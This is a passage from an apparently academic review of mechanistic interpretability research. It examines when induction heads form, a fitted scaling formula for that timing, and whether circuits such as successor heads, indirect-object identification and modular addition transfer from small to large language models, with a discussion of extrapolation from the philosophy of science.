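The boundary doesn't carry over well to natural text. Aoyama and colleagues measured both numbers in four collections of text, and the table shows their results for contexts of 1,024 tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser. The last column shows the result of applying their formula to these frequencies, a calculation that isn't in their paper.

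| Text collection | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability needed by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| FineWeb | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dolma | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The Pile | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

CC-100 falls short of the fitted boundary, yet the natural-language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on it formed induction heads even with contexts of only 64 tokens, where the reliability is 0.07. One likely reason is that repetition in natural text is uneven. "Durs" is almost always followed by "leys", while "the" could be followed by almost anything, and an average over both hides the reliable cases. The artificial text applied the same rates to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is realistic. They also fitted the boundary to models with a smaller vocabulary and contexts of 64 tokens. The boundary is good evidence that copying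 has to be both possible and dependable to be worth learning, but its numbers shouldn't be used as a threshold for real training data.

It is less clear whether more repetition also makes the heads form *sooner*. In the natural-language models, a larger share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads stronger and their rise steeper, without clearly changing when it began. Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, made an induction circuit form up to four times as fast by repeating the relevant token within each prompt. Too much repetition was counterproductive, because the model learned to choose the most frequent value instead of matching. In experiments with the Pythia models, Chen and colleagues also found that the heads formed earlier with more of the influential, repetitive samples. The results may differ because the studies define the moment of formation differently.

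### A formula for when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a formula for the timing. An update is one adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of $B$ sequences with $C$ tokens each. The number of updates before induction heads begin to form is approximately

$$U = e^{13.26}\, B^{-0.37}\, C^{-0.62}$$

Each update uses $B \times C$ tokens, so the number of training tokens is

$$N = U B C = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

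Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. The formula has no term for the number of parameters. Aoyama and colleagues tried adding one and found that model size was not a significant predictor.

They fitted the formula to 35 models, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This correlation overstates how well the formula predicts, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $BC$, which is known in advance and ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Even a poor prediction of the updates would give a high correlation for the tokens.

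Their cross-validation is a better test. They fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, repeating this five times with different groups. For the models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the number of updates (on a logarithmic scale). But the paper doesn't describe fitting it to small models alone and then predicting the large ones, which is the test needed to justify projecting across scale.

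The evidence on size is also thinner than the range of model sizes suggests. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters themselves, with various batch and context sizes. Above 410 million parameters, they had only Pythia models. All six of their Pythia models share a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, so the formula gives the same answer for each. Pythia's checkpoints are also too widely spaced to show a moderate effect of size.

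The fit also rules out a large effect of model size, but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent of model size runs from −0.130 to 0.125. From 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters is a factor of about 140 (the paper gives this as more than three orders of magnitude, but it is just over two). Over that range, the interval allows anything from about half as many updates to almost twice as many. A moderate effect would be consistent with the more than twofold difference that Chen and colleagues saw among small Pythia models, though the smallest of these is below the range of the fit.

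### Checking the formula on three sets of models

The predictions in this table are new calculations from the published formula, not results that Aoyama and colleagues report.

| Models | $B$ | $C$ | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues' own | 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million | About 53 million |
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 0.8 billion | Heads present by 2.1 billion |
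| Anthropic's small models | 128 | 8,192 | 360 | 0.4 billion | 1 to 3 billion |

The predicted and observed figures in the first two rows agree reasonably well, but both kinds of model were used to fit the law. The observed figure in the first row is an average over three random seeds. Anthropic's models were not used in the fit, so they are the closest thing to an outside test. Their updates contained about 1 million tokens, or about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The predicted 0.4 billion tokens is well below even the start of the window that Olsson and colleagues reported.

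Different definitions explain some of the gap. Aoyama and colleagues date formation from when the best head's prefix-matching score begins to rise, whereas the reported window covers the whole change. They also fitted a formula to a later sign of formation, the model's accuracy at completing repeated random strings. For Anthropic's settings, that formula gives 0.54 billion tokens, which is closer but still too early.

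Warm-up could account for much more, because a low learning rate keeps the early updates small. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, warm-up lasted for 1% of training, or 10 million tokens, and ended long before the heads formed. In Anthropic's small models, it lasted until 1.5 billion tokens. If the rate rose linearly and progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, these models would need about 1.06 billion tokens to make as much progress as 0.37 billion tokens would give at the full rate. That is just inside the observed window. This is a rough estimate, because the peak learning rates may also have differed.

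Another possible reason is that the formula doesn't hold for such long contexts. It was fitted to contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, a quarter of the length in Anthropic's models, and may already be inaccurate at 2,048. With a batch size of 16, the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained with three random seeds took about 3,200 updates at a context of 1,024 tokens and 2,900 at 2,048. The formula predicts a much larger drop, from 2,800 to 1,800. If increasing the context beyond 1,024 tokens doesn't reduce the number of updates, a model with a batch size of 128 would need about 970, the number Aoyama and colleagues measured at 1,024. At Anthropic's 1 million tokens per update, that is 1.0 billion tokens.

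There is a theoretical reason to expect this. In the toy model of Muşat and colleagues, a longer context delays the heads because there are more wrong places to attend to. In language models, a longer context also provides more tokens per update and more repetition, both of which help the heads form. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these two benefits level off at some length while the search keeps getting harder, so very long contexts could make the heads form later. They offer this only as a plausible explanation. Over most of the range tested, the toy models and the fitted formula disagree about the direction of the effect, so the theory explains the suddenness of the change much better than its timing.

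Vocabulary is a less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may make copying harder to learn and so delay induction heads. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the time grew with vocabulary size to the power of 0.79. By that rule, Anthropic's vocabulary would need to be about 3.5 times the size of GPT-2's to explain the difference between 0.37 billion and 1 billion tokens. But the models that Elhage and colleagues described a few months earlier had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, close to GPT-2's.

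The formula may be less accurate for OLMo 1B, which was also left out of the fit. For updates of a few million tokens and a context of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, it predicts that the heads form after roughly 1 billion tokens of training. Xu gives two conflicting figures for when induction starts in this model, about 10 billion tokens and 2 billion. If 10 billion is right, the formula is off by about a factor of ten. But 2 billion is the first public checkpoint, so if induction was already present there, the heads could have formed when predicted.

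The formula contains two training settings and three fitted numbers, none of which comes from the circuit itself. Someone who knew nothing about previous-token heads could have found it by recording when models learn to repeat random strings. Its success so far is evidence that the timing depends little on model size, which supports the projection. It is not evidence that understanding the mechanism made the timing predictable. Nobody has yet published a forecast for a model much larger than 7 billion parameters and then checked it against early checkpoints.

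## How other mechanisms fared when carried from small models to large

Induction heads have turned up in many families of transformers, but one success doesn't tell us whether mechanisms usually carry over from small models to large ones. Researchers have also tried to carry over heads that count, a circuit that picks the right name in a sentence, and the way small transformers add. Others have used small recall tasks to decide which large models to build. The five claims also fit these cases if we make two of them more general. The loss claim becomes "a mechanism does most of the narrow job for which researchers identified it", and the few-shot claim becomes "the mechanism also explains some broader ability".

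### Heads that count

A successor head turns an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified these heads from a model's weights, much as Elhage and colleagues had identified copying heads. They calculated

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

which is the copying matrix with the model's first MLP layer included. A head passes on "Monday" if attending to it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, months and letters. The test covers what a head does with a token, not where the head attends.

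Researchers first found successor heads in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and in Pythia 1.4B. They later found them in other GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models. The full set of models ranges from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Size doesn't explain why some models lack these heads, since GPT-2 Large doesn't have one under the definition used, but a smaller and a larger GPT-2 model do.

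Gould and colleagues also studied how the head in Pythia 1.4B represents numbers. Using a sparse autoencoder, a method that splits a model's vectors into a few recurring directions, they found ten features that correspond to final digits. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32" and "February". When they took the vector for "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head predicted "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked for 89% of cases with the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of those with months. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed, because the head is biased towards higher numbers in a way that the ten features don't capture. Edits to days or letters didn't work at all. The same pattern of features appeared in Pythia 2.8B and in a medium-sized GPT-2, which is a closer match between models than similar head scores alone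 would show.

The evidence that successor heads do most of a model's counting comes mainly from Pythia 1.4B. On 64 prompts with numbered lists, its successor head contributed more to the right answer than any other head. On ordinary text, counting accounted for about 38% of the head's total reduction in loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms, an unrelated task not implied by its definition.

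In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several mechanisms through training. Successor heads formed without the sudden change that accompanies induction heads, but in the Pythia models the two emerged at about the same time, soon after 2 billion tokens. Late in the training of Pythia 160M, the main successor head lost its function and another head took it over.

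Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested counting in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the same models in which Xu had followed induction heads. Removing five candidate successor heads lowered accuracy by 38, 81 and 2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 21, 58 and 21 points, so the results are weak for all three models. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy far more, by 58 points. However, Xu chose the candidates by whether they attended to the current token, while Gould and colleagues define a successor head by its output. OLMoE could therefore have a successor head that Xu's method missed.

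### The circuit that picks the right name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the prediction to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which together find the names, rule out the one that has occurred twice, and output the other. The main steps are:

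- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and pass on its position. Induction heads supply the same information by another route.
- "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The induction heads here point to an earlier position instead of copying a word into the prediction. The random-token test would not reveal this use.

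When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit's heads with averages, except the MLP layers, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. It did badly on a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether performance drops equally in both. For some sets of heads, the two results differed by as much as 87% of the original preference, so the model must have relevant parts that the explanation leaves out. Removing all the name-mover heads lowered the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over their role.

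The first attempt to find the circuit in a larger model, GPT-2 medium, was not encouraging. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither name. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of more complex behaviour.

Tigges and colleagues had more success with Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They worked out the circuit in the smallest of these and then measured, for each step,

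$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{effect of disabling the known types of head}}{\text{effect of disabling all heads that could affect this step}}$$

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in all the model sizes and throughout training once the circuit had formed. The algorithm therefore persisted even though the individual heads carrying it out changed. One head in Pythia 160M, for example, began moving names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model did not lose the ability.

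This is good evidence that the mechanism persists within one family, but with a share of 50%, much of what is involved may still be unknown. The circuit in Pythia 160M also lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models. Heads that lower the probability of repeated words help in Pythia, whereas Wang and colleagues found that similar heads in GPT-2 small worked against the right answer.

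Xu reached a more pessimistic conclusion after removing four types of head from the three models with a billion active parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model, so Xu argues that the method of finding circuits carries over but the circuits do not. But if removing a type of head has little effect, that doesn't prove the type is unimportant, since removing the name-mover heads has little effect in GPT-2 small either.

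When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition heads of Pythia 1B together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. These classic late heads evidently contribute in Pythia 1B, but they can compensate for one another.

Accuracy is also a crude measure here. OLMoE preferred the right name to the wrong one on over 99% of prompts, but its accuracy was only 58.6%, because it often predicted a word that wasn't a name. Removing its S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the gap between the two names' logits from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads did contribute to its preference for the right name.

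Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the task, ranking the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured over 100,000 examples, or with the 79.7% accuracy reported in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Xu's setup for GPT-2 probably differed, so the claim that models first manage the task at around a billion parameters shouldn't rest on the 57% result.

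The models may agree more in what they represent than in which heads they use. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares three sizes of GPT-2 with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 on this task. Each model has a small set of directions that carries the answer, and changing the vectors along those directions reverses the model's choice of name. Between pairs of models, the best-matching directions were similar but not identical, with an average correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.29 after shuffling the prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a 370-million-parameter Mamba, which has no attention, solves the task differently, using its convolutions to shift names one position forward.

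### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer only on such sums and worked out how it solved them.

The model places each number on a circle. For a whole number $k$ and $w = 2\pi k/113$, it represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. It then combines them with the rule

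$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the matching rule for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a logit that depends on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer. With $k=1$, each step is about 3.19 degrees. The numbers 55 and 71 lie at 175.2 and 226.2 degrees, and their sum, 401.4 degrees, is the same direction as 41.4 degrees, where 13 lies.

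One circle isn't enough, because the neighbouring answer 14 scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. With $k=40$, 14 scores −0.61. The model adds up the scores from several values of $k$, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums, then suddenly got the new ones right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues showed that the circuit had been forming gradually before the jump. Unlike with induction heads, the jump in performance came well after the mechanism began to form.

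Other toy models then turned out to add differently. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above the "clock" and described a rival, the "pizza", which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. In complex notation, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12\left(e^{iwa} + e^{iwb}\right) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right) e^{\,iw(a+b)/2}$$

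All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, and the model can get the answer from that line. The method works less well for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre and gives little information about their sum. Small changes in a model's settings can determine which method it learns.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the question to other mathematical operations of the same general kind and found mixed evidence. They could predict the family of circuits a network would draw on, but not which members it would learn or in what order. If toy models trained on the same task learn different circuits, a circuit found in one of them can at most suggest candidates for what a larger model does.

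The task is also different for large models, since ordinary text contains decimal sums and very few sums modulo 113. Even small transformers use a different method when the task changes. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Quirke and Barez in which transformers trained on multi-digit addition processed the digits in parallel, using different algorithms for different positions.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path, working out the last digit along another, and then combining the two. This is similar to neither toy model. But working out the last digit is addition modulo 10, and the number features that Gould and colleagues found also track remainders after division by 10. So one ingredient of the toy solution, representing a number by its position in a repeating cycle, has a plausible counterpart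 in larger models, though this doesn't imply that they contain the complete circuit.

### Small tasks as forecasts

Designers of new architectures have made a more practical kind of projection by testing a design on small artificial tasks before paying to train a large language model with it. They use the results to predict how well the large model will perform, without assuming that it will work in the same way as the model they tested.

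*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) used two such tasks to find out why state-space models lagged behind transformers. In the "induction head" task, a special token appears in a string of random tokens and again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. The other task, associative recall, is the kind of key-and-value lookup that Arora and colleagues later used. The table gives the scores of two-layer models.

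| Design | Score on the induction-head task | Score on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |

S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space designs. H3 is the paper's own design, built to solve these tasks. On ordinary web text, H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer's perplexity, and a hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by 1 point. The tasks had exposed a real weakness in the older designs. But H3 and attention scored almost the same on them, so no one could have predicted from those scores that combining the two would work better than attention alone.

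Poli and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, turned this approach into a standard procedure with six tasks: recall from the context, two harder versions of it (one with approximate matches, one with added noise), selective copying, compression and memorisation. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that a design's scores on the small tasks correlated with its loss at larger sizes.

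Of the four cases, this comes closest to a forecast that people could act on, because the small tests take little enough compute to run before the large models exist. It supports the view that recall matters for the loss at every size, but it reveals little about mechanisms, since Mamba and transformers can solve the same recall task with different parts. A good recall score also does not guarantee good few-shot performance, since Mamba can learn recall but did badly on the film reviews in *Jamba*.

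### Testing transfer across sizes

Most of these studies looked for one known mechanism in other models. Three recent studies measured more systematically what stays the same as models get larger.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined previous-token heads, which work with induction heads in the two-layer circuit. The study covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, though it emerged somewhat earlier and peaked higher in the larger models. The layers in which the heads appeared varied much more than the timing. Few other studies have used enough seeds to separate the effect of model size from that of the seed, but the largest of these models is still small.

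Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads one has to remove to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task. For induction, the count was 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only 2 to 6 in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For picking the right name, it was 2 to 5 in Pythia and one in Qwen. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values.

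The families differ greatly, but the explanation is less certain. Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Removing one shared set of values from a Qwen model disables six or seven heads at once, so the counts aren't quite comparable. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for picking names was in the first layer. Xu found that removing almost any five heads from the first layer of OLMo 1B ruined its counting, probably because those heads do basic processing of the input. Venkatesh's control, a random head from a middle layer, can't rule out this kind of general damage.

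Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. They scored the importance of every attention head and MLP layer in the small model, giving a list of numbers $s_S$, and learned a matrix $W$ that converts it into scores for the large model:

$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W$$

To test the prediction, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring parts of the large model intact and measured how much of its behaviour remained. The results below are for Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For the last column, they learned $W$ only from other tasks.

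| Task | Random matrix | Importance measured in the large model | Predicted from the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right name | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Easy science questions | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The predictions beat the random matrix on every task and sometimes beat direct measurement, but the latter is a weak comparison because direct measurement hardly did better than chance on the first three tasks. Scrambling the small model's scores made the predictions worse, so the small circuit contained useful information. But learning $W$ requires running experiments on the large model, so the method can save work on an existing model but can't make predictions about one that doesn't exist yet. Transfer also weakened as the difference in size grew, and it was much weaker for Qwen2.5, even though a threefold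 difference is tiny compared with the step from a two-layer model to a commercial one.

### How the cases compare

| Claim | Successor heads | Name-picking circuit | Modular addition | Recall tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Held from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, with gaps | Held in Pythia up to 2.8 billion; mixed elsewhere | Complete circuit not established in large models | Doesn't apply: no particular component |
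| Timing | Similar in Pythia, but without a sudden change | Similar in Pythia | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Narrow job | Held for numbered lists in one model | Known heads explain most of it in Pythia | Held only in toy models | Scores correlated with loss up to 7 billion parameters |
| Broader ability | Not tested | Not tested | Not established | Uncertain |
| Same circuit | Similar number features in three models | Similar algorithm, different heads | Varied even among toy models | Not claimed |

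The finding that a mechanism exists carried over to large models best, as it did for induction heads, while the details of its exact circuit carried over worst. Induction heads stand out mainly for how widely researchers have found them and for the sudden change in loss that accompanies them. The other mechanisms have no comparable link to a change in the model as a whole.

The comparison also counts against a simple rule based on size. *Position* (2025), which calls for AI companies to release small versions of their models for research, argues that small-model findings "reliably generalize". Its reasons are that models' internal representations become more alike as the models get larger, and that performance improves smoothly with size. But loss can fall smoothly even when the underlying mechanism changes, and Xu's three models differed considerably at the same active size.

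### The attempts that nobody published

Counting these cases would not give a reliable estimate of how often mechanisms carry over, because failures are probably less likely to be published. A researcher who looks for a small model's mechanism in a larger one and finds nothing may not know whether the mechanism is absent or the search was poor, and has little reason to write it up. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose researchers tried 20 mechanisms and 5 carried over. If they published all 5 successes and 3 of the 15 failures, the published success rate would be 63%, when the true rate was 25%.

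The bias can also favor negative results. Once a mechanism is famous, failing to find it becomes interesting, and both Xu and Venkatesh present their results as challenges to common assumptions. But this applies only to mechanisms that have already had some success. If someone noticed a head in a two-layer model and could not find it anywhere else, it would never become famous enough for its absence from other models to be interesting.

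The choice of tasks also favours success. To compare models of different sizes, Tigges and colleagues had to pick tasks simple enough for the small ones. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. Abilities that appear only in large models have no small-model mechanism to carry over, so they never count as failures.

The models studied are just as unrepresentative. Much of the evidence on size comes from the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data and are therefore more likely to give similar results. Very large models are nearly absent. Shao and colleagues note that most circuit research concerns models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. One exception is a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. According to Venkatesh, the standard methods worked there, but the researchers only partly understood the components they found. Trott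 points out that researchers have no clear idea what a representative sample of language models would be.

To measure how often mechanisms carry over, researchers would have to list mechanisms found in small models, record their predictions for specific larger ones, and publish every result, including failures, which would be as useful as successes. Such predictions would be the kind of claim that others can reproduce and prove wrong, which Barez and colleagues mention as a recent demand on interpretability research.

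## When a small model's mechanism is evidence about a large one

Nobody knows how often mechanisms carry over, so the case for projecting a particular one has to come from what researchers know about that mechanism. Olsson and colleagues made such a case for induction heads in the last of their six arguments, which draws on the other five. It amounts to this:

1. In small models, induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference.
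2. Large models give much the same measurements as small ones. Induction heads form, the token-loss difference jumps to about 0.4 nats, and the losses follow a similar path through training.
3. If another mechanism did most of the work above a certain size, at least one of these measurements would look different there.
4. Therefore, induction heads also produce most of the token-loss difference in large models.

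Olsson and colleagues phrase the third premise as a challenge to explain where the mechanism changes, if it does, and why none of their measurements show the change. They rate the argument only as an analogy, and warn that extrapolating over many orders of magnitude calls for caution because large models often behave very differently from small ones.

They also propose a rival hypothesis under which the third premise could fail. In large models, other heads that build on an earlier head's output might also form during the phase change and account for more of the jump than induction heads do. The induction heads would still pass the random-token test, and the losses would still jump.

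The value of the matching measurements, $M$, therefore depends on how likely they would be under each hypothesis:

$$\frac{P(\text{induction} \mid M)}{P(\text{other heads} \mid M)} = \frac{P(\text{induction})}{P(\text{other heads})} \times \frac{P(M \mid \text{induction})}{P(M \mid \text{other heads})}$$

Suppose the induction hypothesis and its rival start out equally likely, and the measurements would match with probability 0.9 if induction heads were the main mechanism. If they would match with probability 0.1 under the rival hypothesis, observing a match raises the probability of the induction hypothesis from 50% to 90%. If they would match with probability 0.6 under the rival, a match raises it only to 60%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because the rival hypothesis predicts nearly the same curves.

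A mechanism's importance can change with model size without any sign in its scores. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, function vector heads became much more important for few-shot learning than induction heads as size increased, but neither type's scores showed a matching trend.

### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they use rats to learn about people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this kind of inference extrapolation, and asks what could justify it when the two populations differ. The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless we know of a reason it wouldn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, the language model researcher Trott points out that this policy, oddly, makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know about the two populations.

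A better justification would be that both populations have the same mechanism. But establishing this seems to require knowing the mechanism in the target population, and then there would be no need to extrapolate. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where the two mechanisms are likely to differ. The main example is aflatoxin, a toxin from mould that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too (Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*). Researchers couldn't ethically give people aflatoxin, so they compared how the three species process it. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified it very effectively while rats and humans did not, so rats were the better guide to its effects in humans.

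Ideally, researchers compare the two species at a bottleneck, a late stage that any effect on the outcome has to pass through. If the toxin's effects reach the bottleneck in both species, any earlier differences evidently didn't stop them, so researchers don't need to trace every step in humans.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that this escapes the circle. The comparison relied on studies of human metabolism and human cells, and they argue that those studies make the rat study redundant. That seems too strong, because the human studies alone didn't show that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. But their other objections apply quite directly to induction heads.

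An unknown mechanism can bypass the supposed bottleneck. Doctors expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took encainide or flecainide, two such drugs, died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had another effect that nobody had suspected. In a large language model, the other composed heads could provide such a bypass.

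Another objection is that researchers usually discover mechanisms in tightly controlled conditions, which may not resemble the setting that matters. In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs, including steroids, but a clinical study found no drop in the levels of certain steroids. Tests on random tokens are similarly artificial. They isolate induction by removing every other pattern, so they provide little evidence about how much a head contributes on ordinary text.

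Dragulinescu replies to Howick that evidence about mechanisms should still help when combined with population studies, even if neither is enough alone. For language models, this would mean combining the circuit found in small models with ablations in large ones.

### What the random-token test can settle

The random-token test avoids the circle for the claim that a large model has induction heads, because researchers can run the test on that model directly and don't need to extrapolate. Howick and colleagues' complaint about redundancy then applies. Once a head in Llama-3-8B has passed the test, the two-layer models add no evidence that it exists. But without the two-layer models, nobody would have known to look for such a head or how to test for it.

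The loss bump is less useful because it comes at the end of the causal chain, and any mechanism that made a model much better at using earlier text could produce one. The prefix-matching score measures an intermediate stage, but only on one of many paths to the prediction. Transformers have few bottlenecks of the kind Steel requires, because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and later components may or may not use it.

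Khosrowi's analysis of policy experiments helps to explain why the small models can't settle the loss claim. Suppose an intervention $X$ affects an outcome $Y$, and the size of the effect depends on some other variable $W$:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta X} = b + gW$$

Here, $X$ could be the presence of induction heads, $Y$ the token-loss difference, and $W$ the strength of other mechanisms that can do the same job. The coefficient $g$ would be negative, because removing induction heads affects a model less when it has good substitutes. A two-layer attention-only model has hardly any substitutes, so $W$ is close to zero and ablations there measure only $b$. Even perfect knowledge of the small model would leave $g$ unknown. If $b$ were 0.4 nats and the substitutes in a large model could make up three quarters of that, removing its induction heads would lower $Y$ by only 0.1 nats.

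Steel's own theorem about extrapolation has a similar limit, because it concerns only the direction of an effect. As Russo (2009) describes it in *Comparative process tracing*, the theorem requires that the mechanism never has conflicting positive and negative effects in the population studied. Then, if a cause raises the outcome there, it also raises it in the target population, as long as the mechanism is intact in at least some members. Applied to induction heads, the theorem would support the claim that they contribute something in large models, but not that they contribute most of the improvement. Induction heads also meet the theorem's requirement only on average, since literal copying makes some predictions worse, such as the first "Mrs Potter".

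Russo also notes that the theorem doesn't identify the mechanism in the target, because several mechanisms could produce the same data. For induction heads, this means that evidence for the loss claim doesn't by itself establish the same-circuit claim.

AI researchers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can remove heads from any model whose weights they have without harming anyone. The circle remains a problem for models that outsiders can't inspect and for models that nobody has built yet. Khosrowi argues that Steel's method is much better suited to explaining an effect that has already occurred than to predicting the effect of something untried. Olsson and colleagues had already seen the jump in their large models and were trying to explain it. A researcher who wants to predict what next year's model will contain has no such observations to compare.

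### One behaviour, two circuits

Defining induction heads by their behaviour makes them easy to find in large models, but heads with different circuits can then fall into the same category. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. In 1967, Hilary Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all feel pain, although their brains differ, and concluded that pain isn't identical to any one physical state of the brain. In 1974, Jerry Fodor developed the idea into an argument that psychology can't be reduced to physics, because psychological categories don't match physical ones.

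Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that such categories may be poorly suited to science. Jade, for example, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of samples of jade have all been green, but every one of them was jadeite. We would then have learned nothing about the colour of nephrite. In Kim's terms, "jade is green" is not projectible, because instances of it don't support expectations about the next piece of jade.

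*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) illustrates the point with 50,000 arthritis patients whom ibuprofen has helped. They all fall under "people with arthritis or lupus", but it would be absurd to conclude that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.

The term "induction head" could cover two different circuits. In the two-layer models, induction heads depend on previous-token heads, whereas the variant suspected in GPT-2 depends on copied position information. Anthropic's 34 models, Pythia and OLMo all keep position information out of the residual stream, so they may all use the same circuit as the two-layer models. Studying more models of this kind wouldn't show whether removing the previous-token heads disables induction in GPT-2. The two circuits may also take different amounts of time to learn, so findings about when induction heads form in these models may not apply to GPT-2 either.

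Kim's remedy is a separate theory for each type of structure. For induction heads, that means carrying the circuit over from one model to another only when both handle position the same way.

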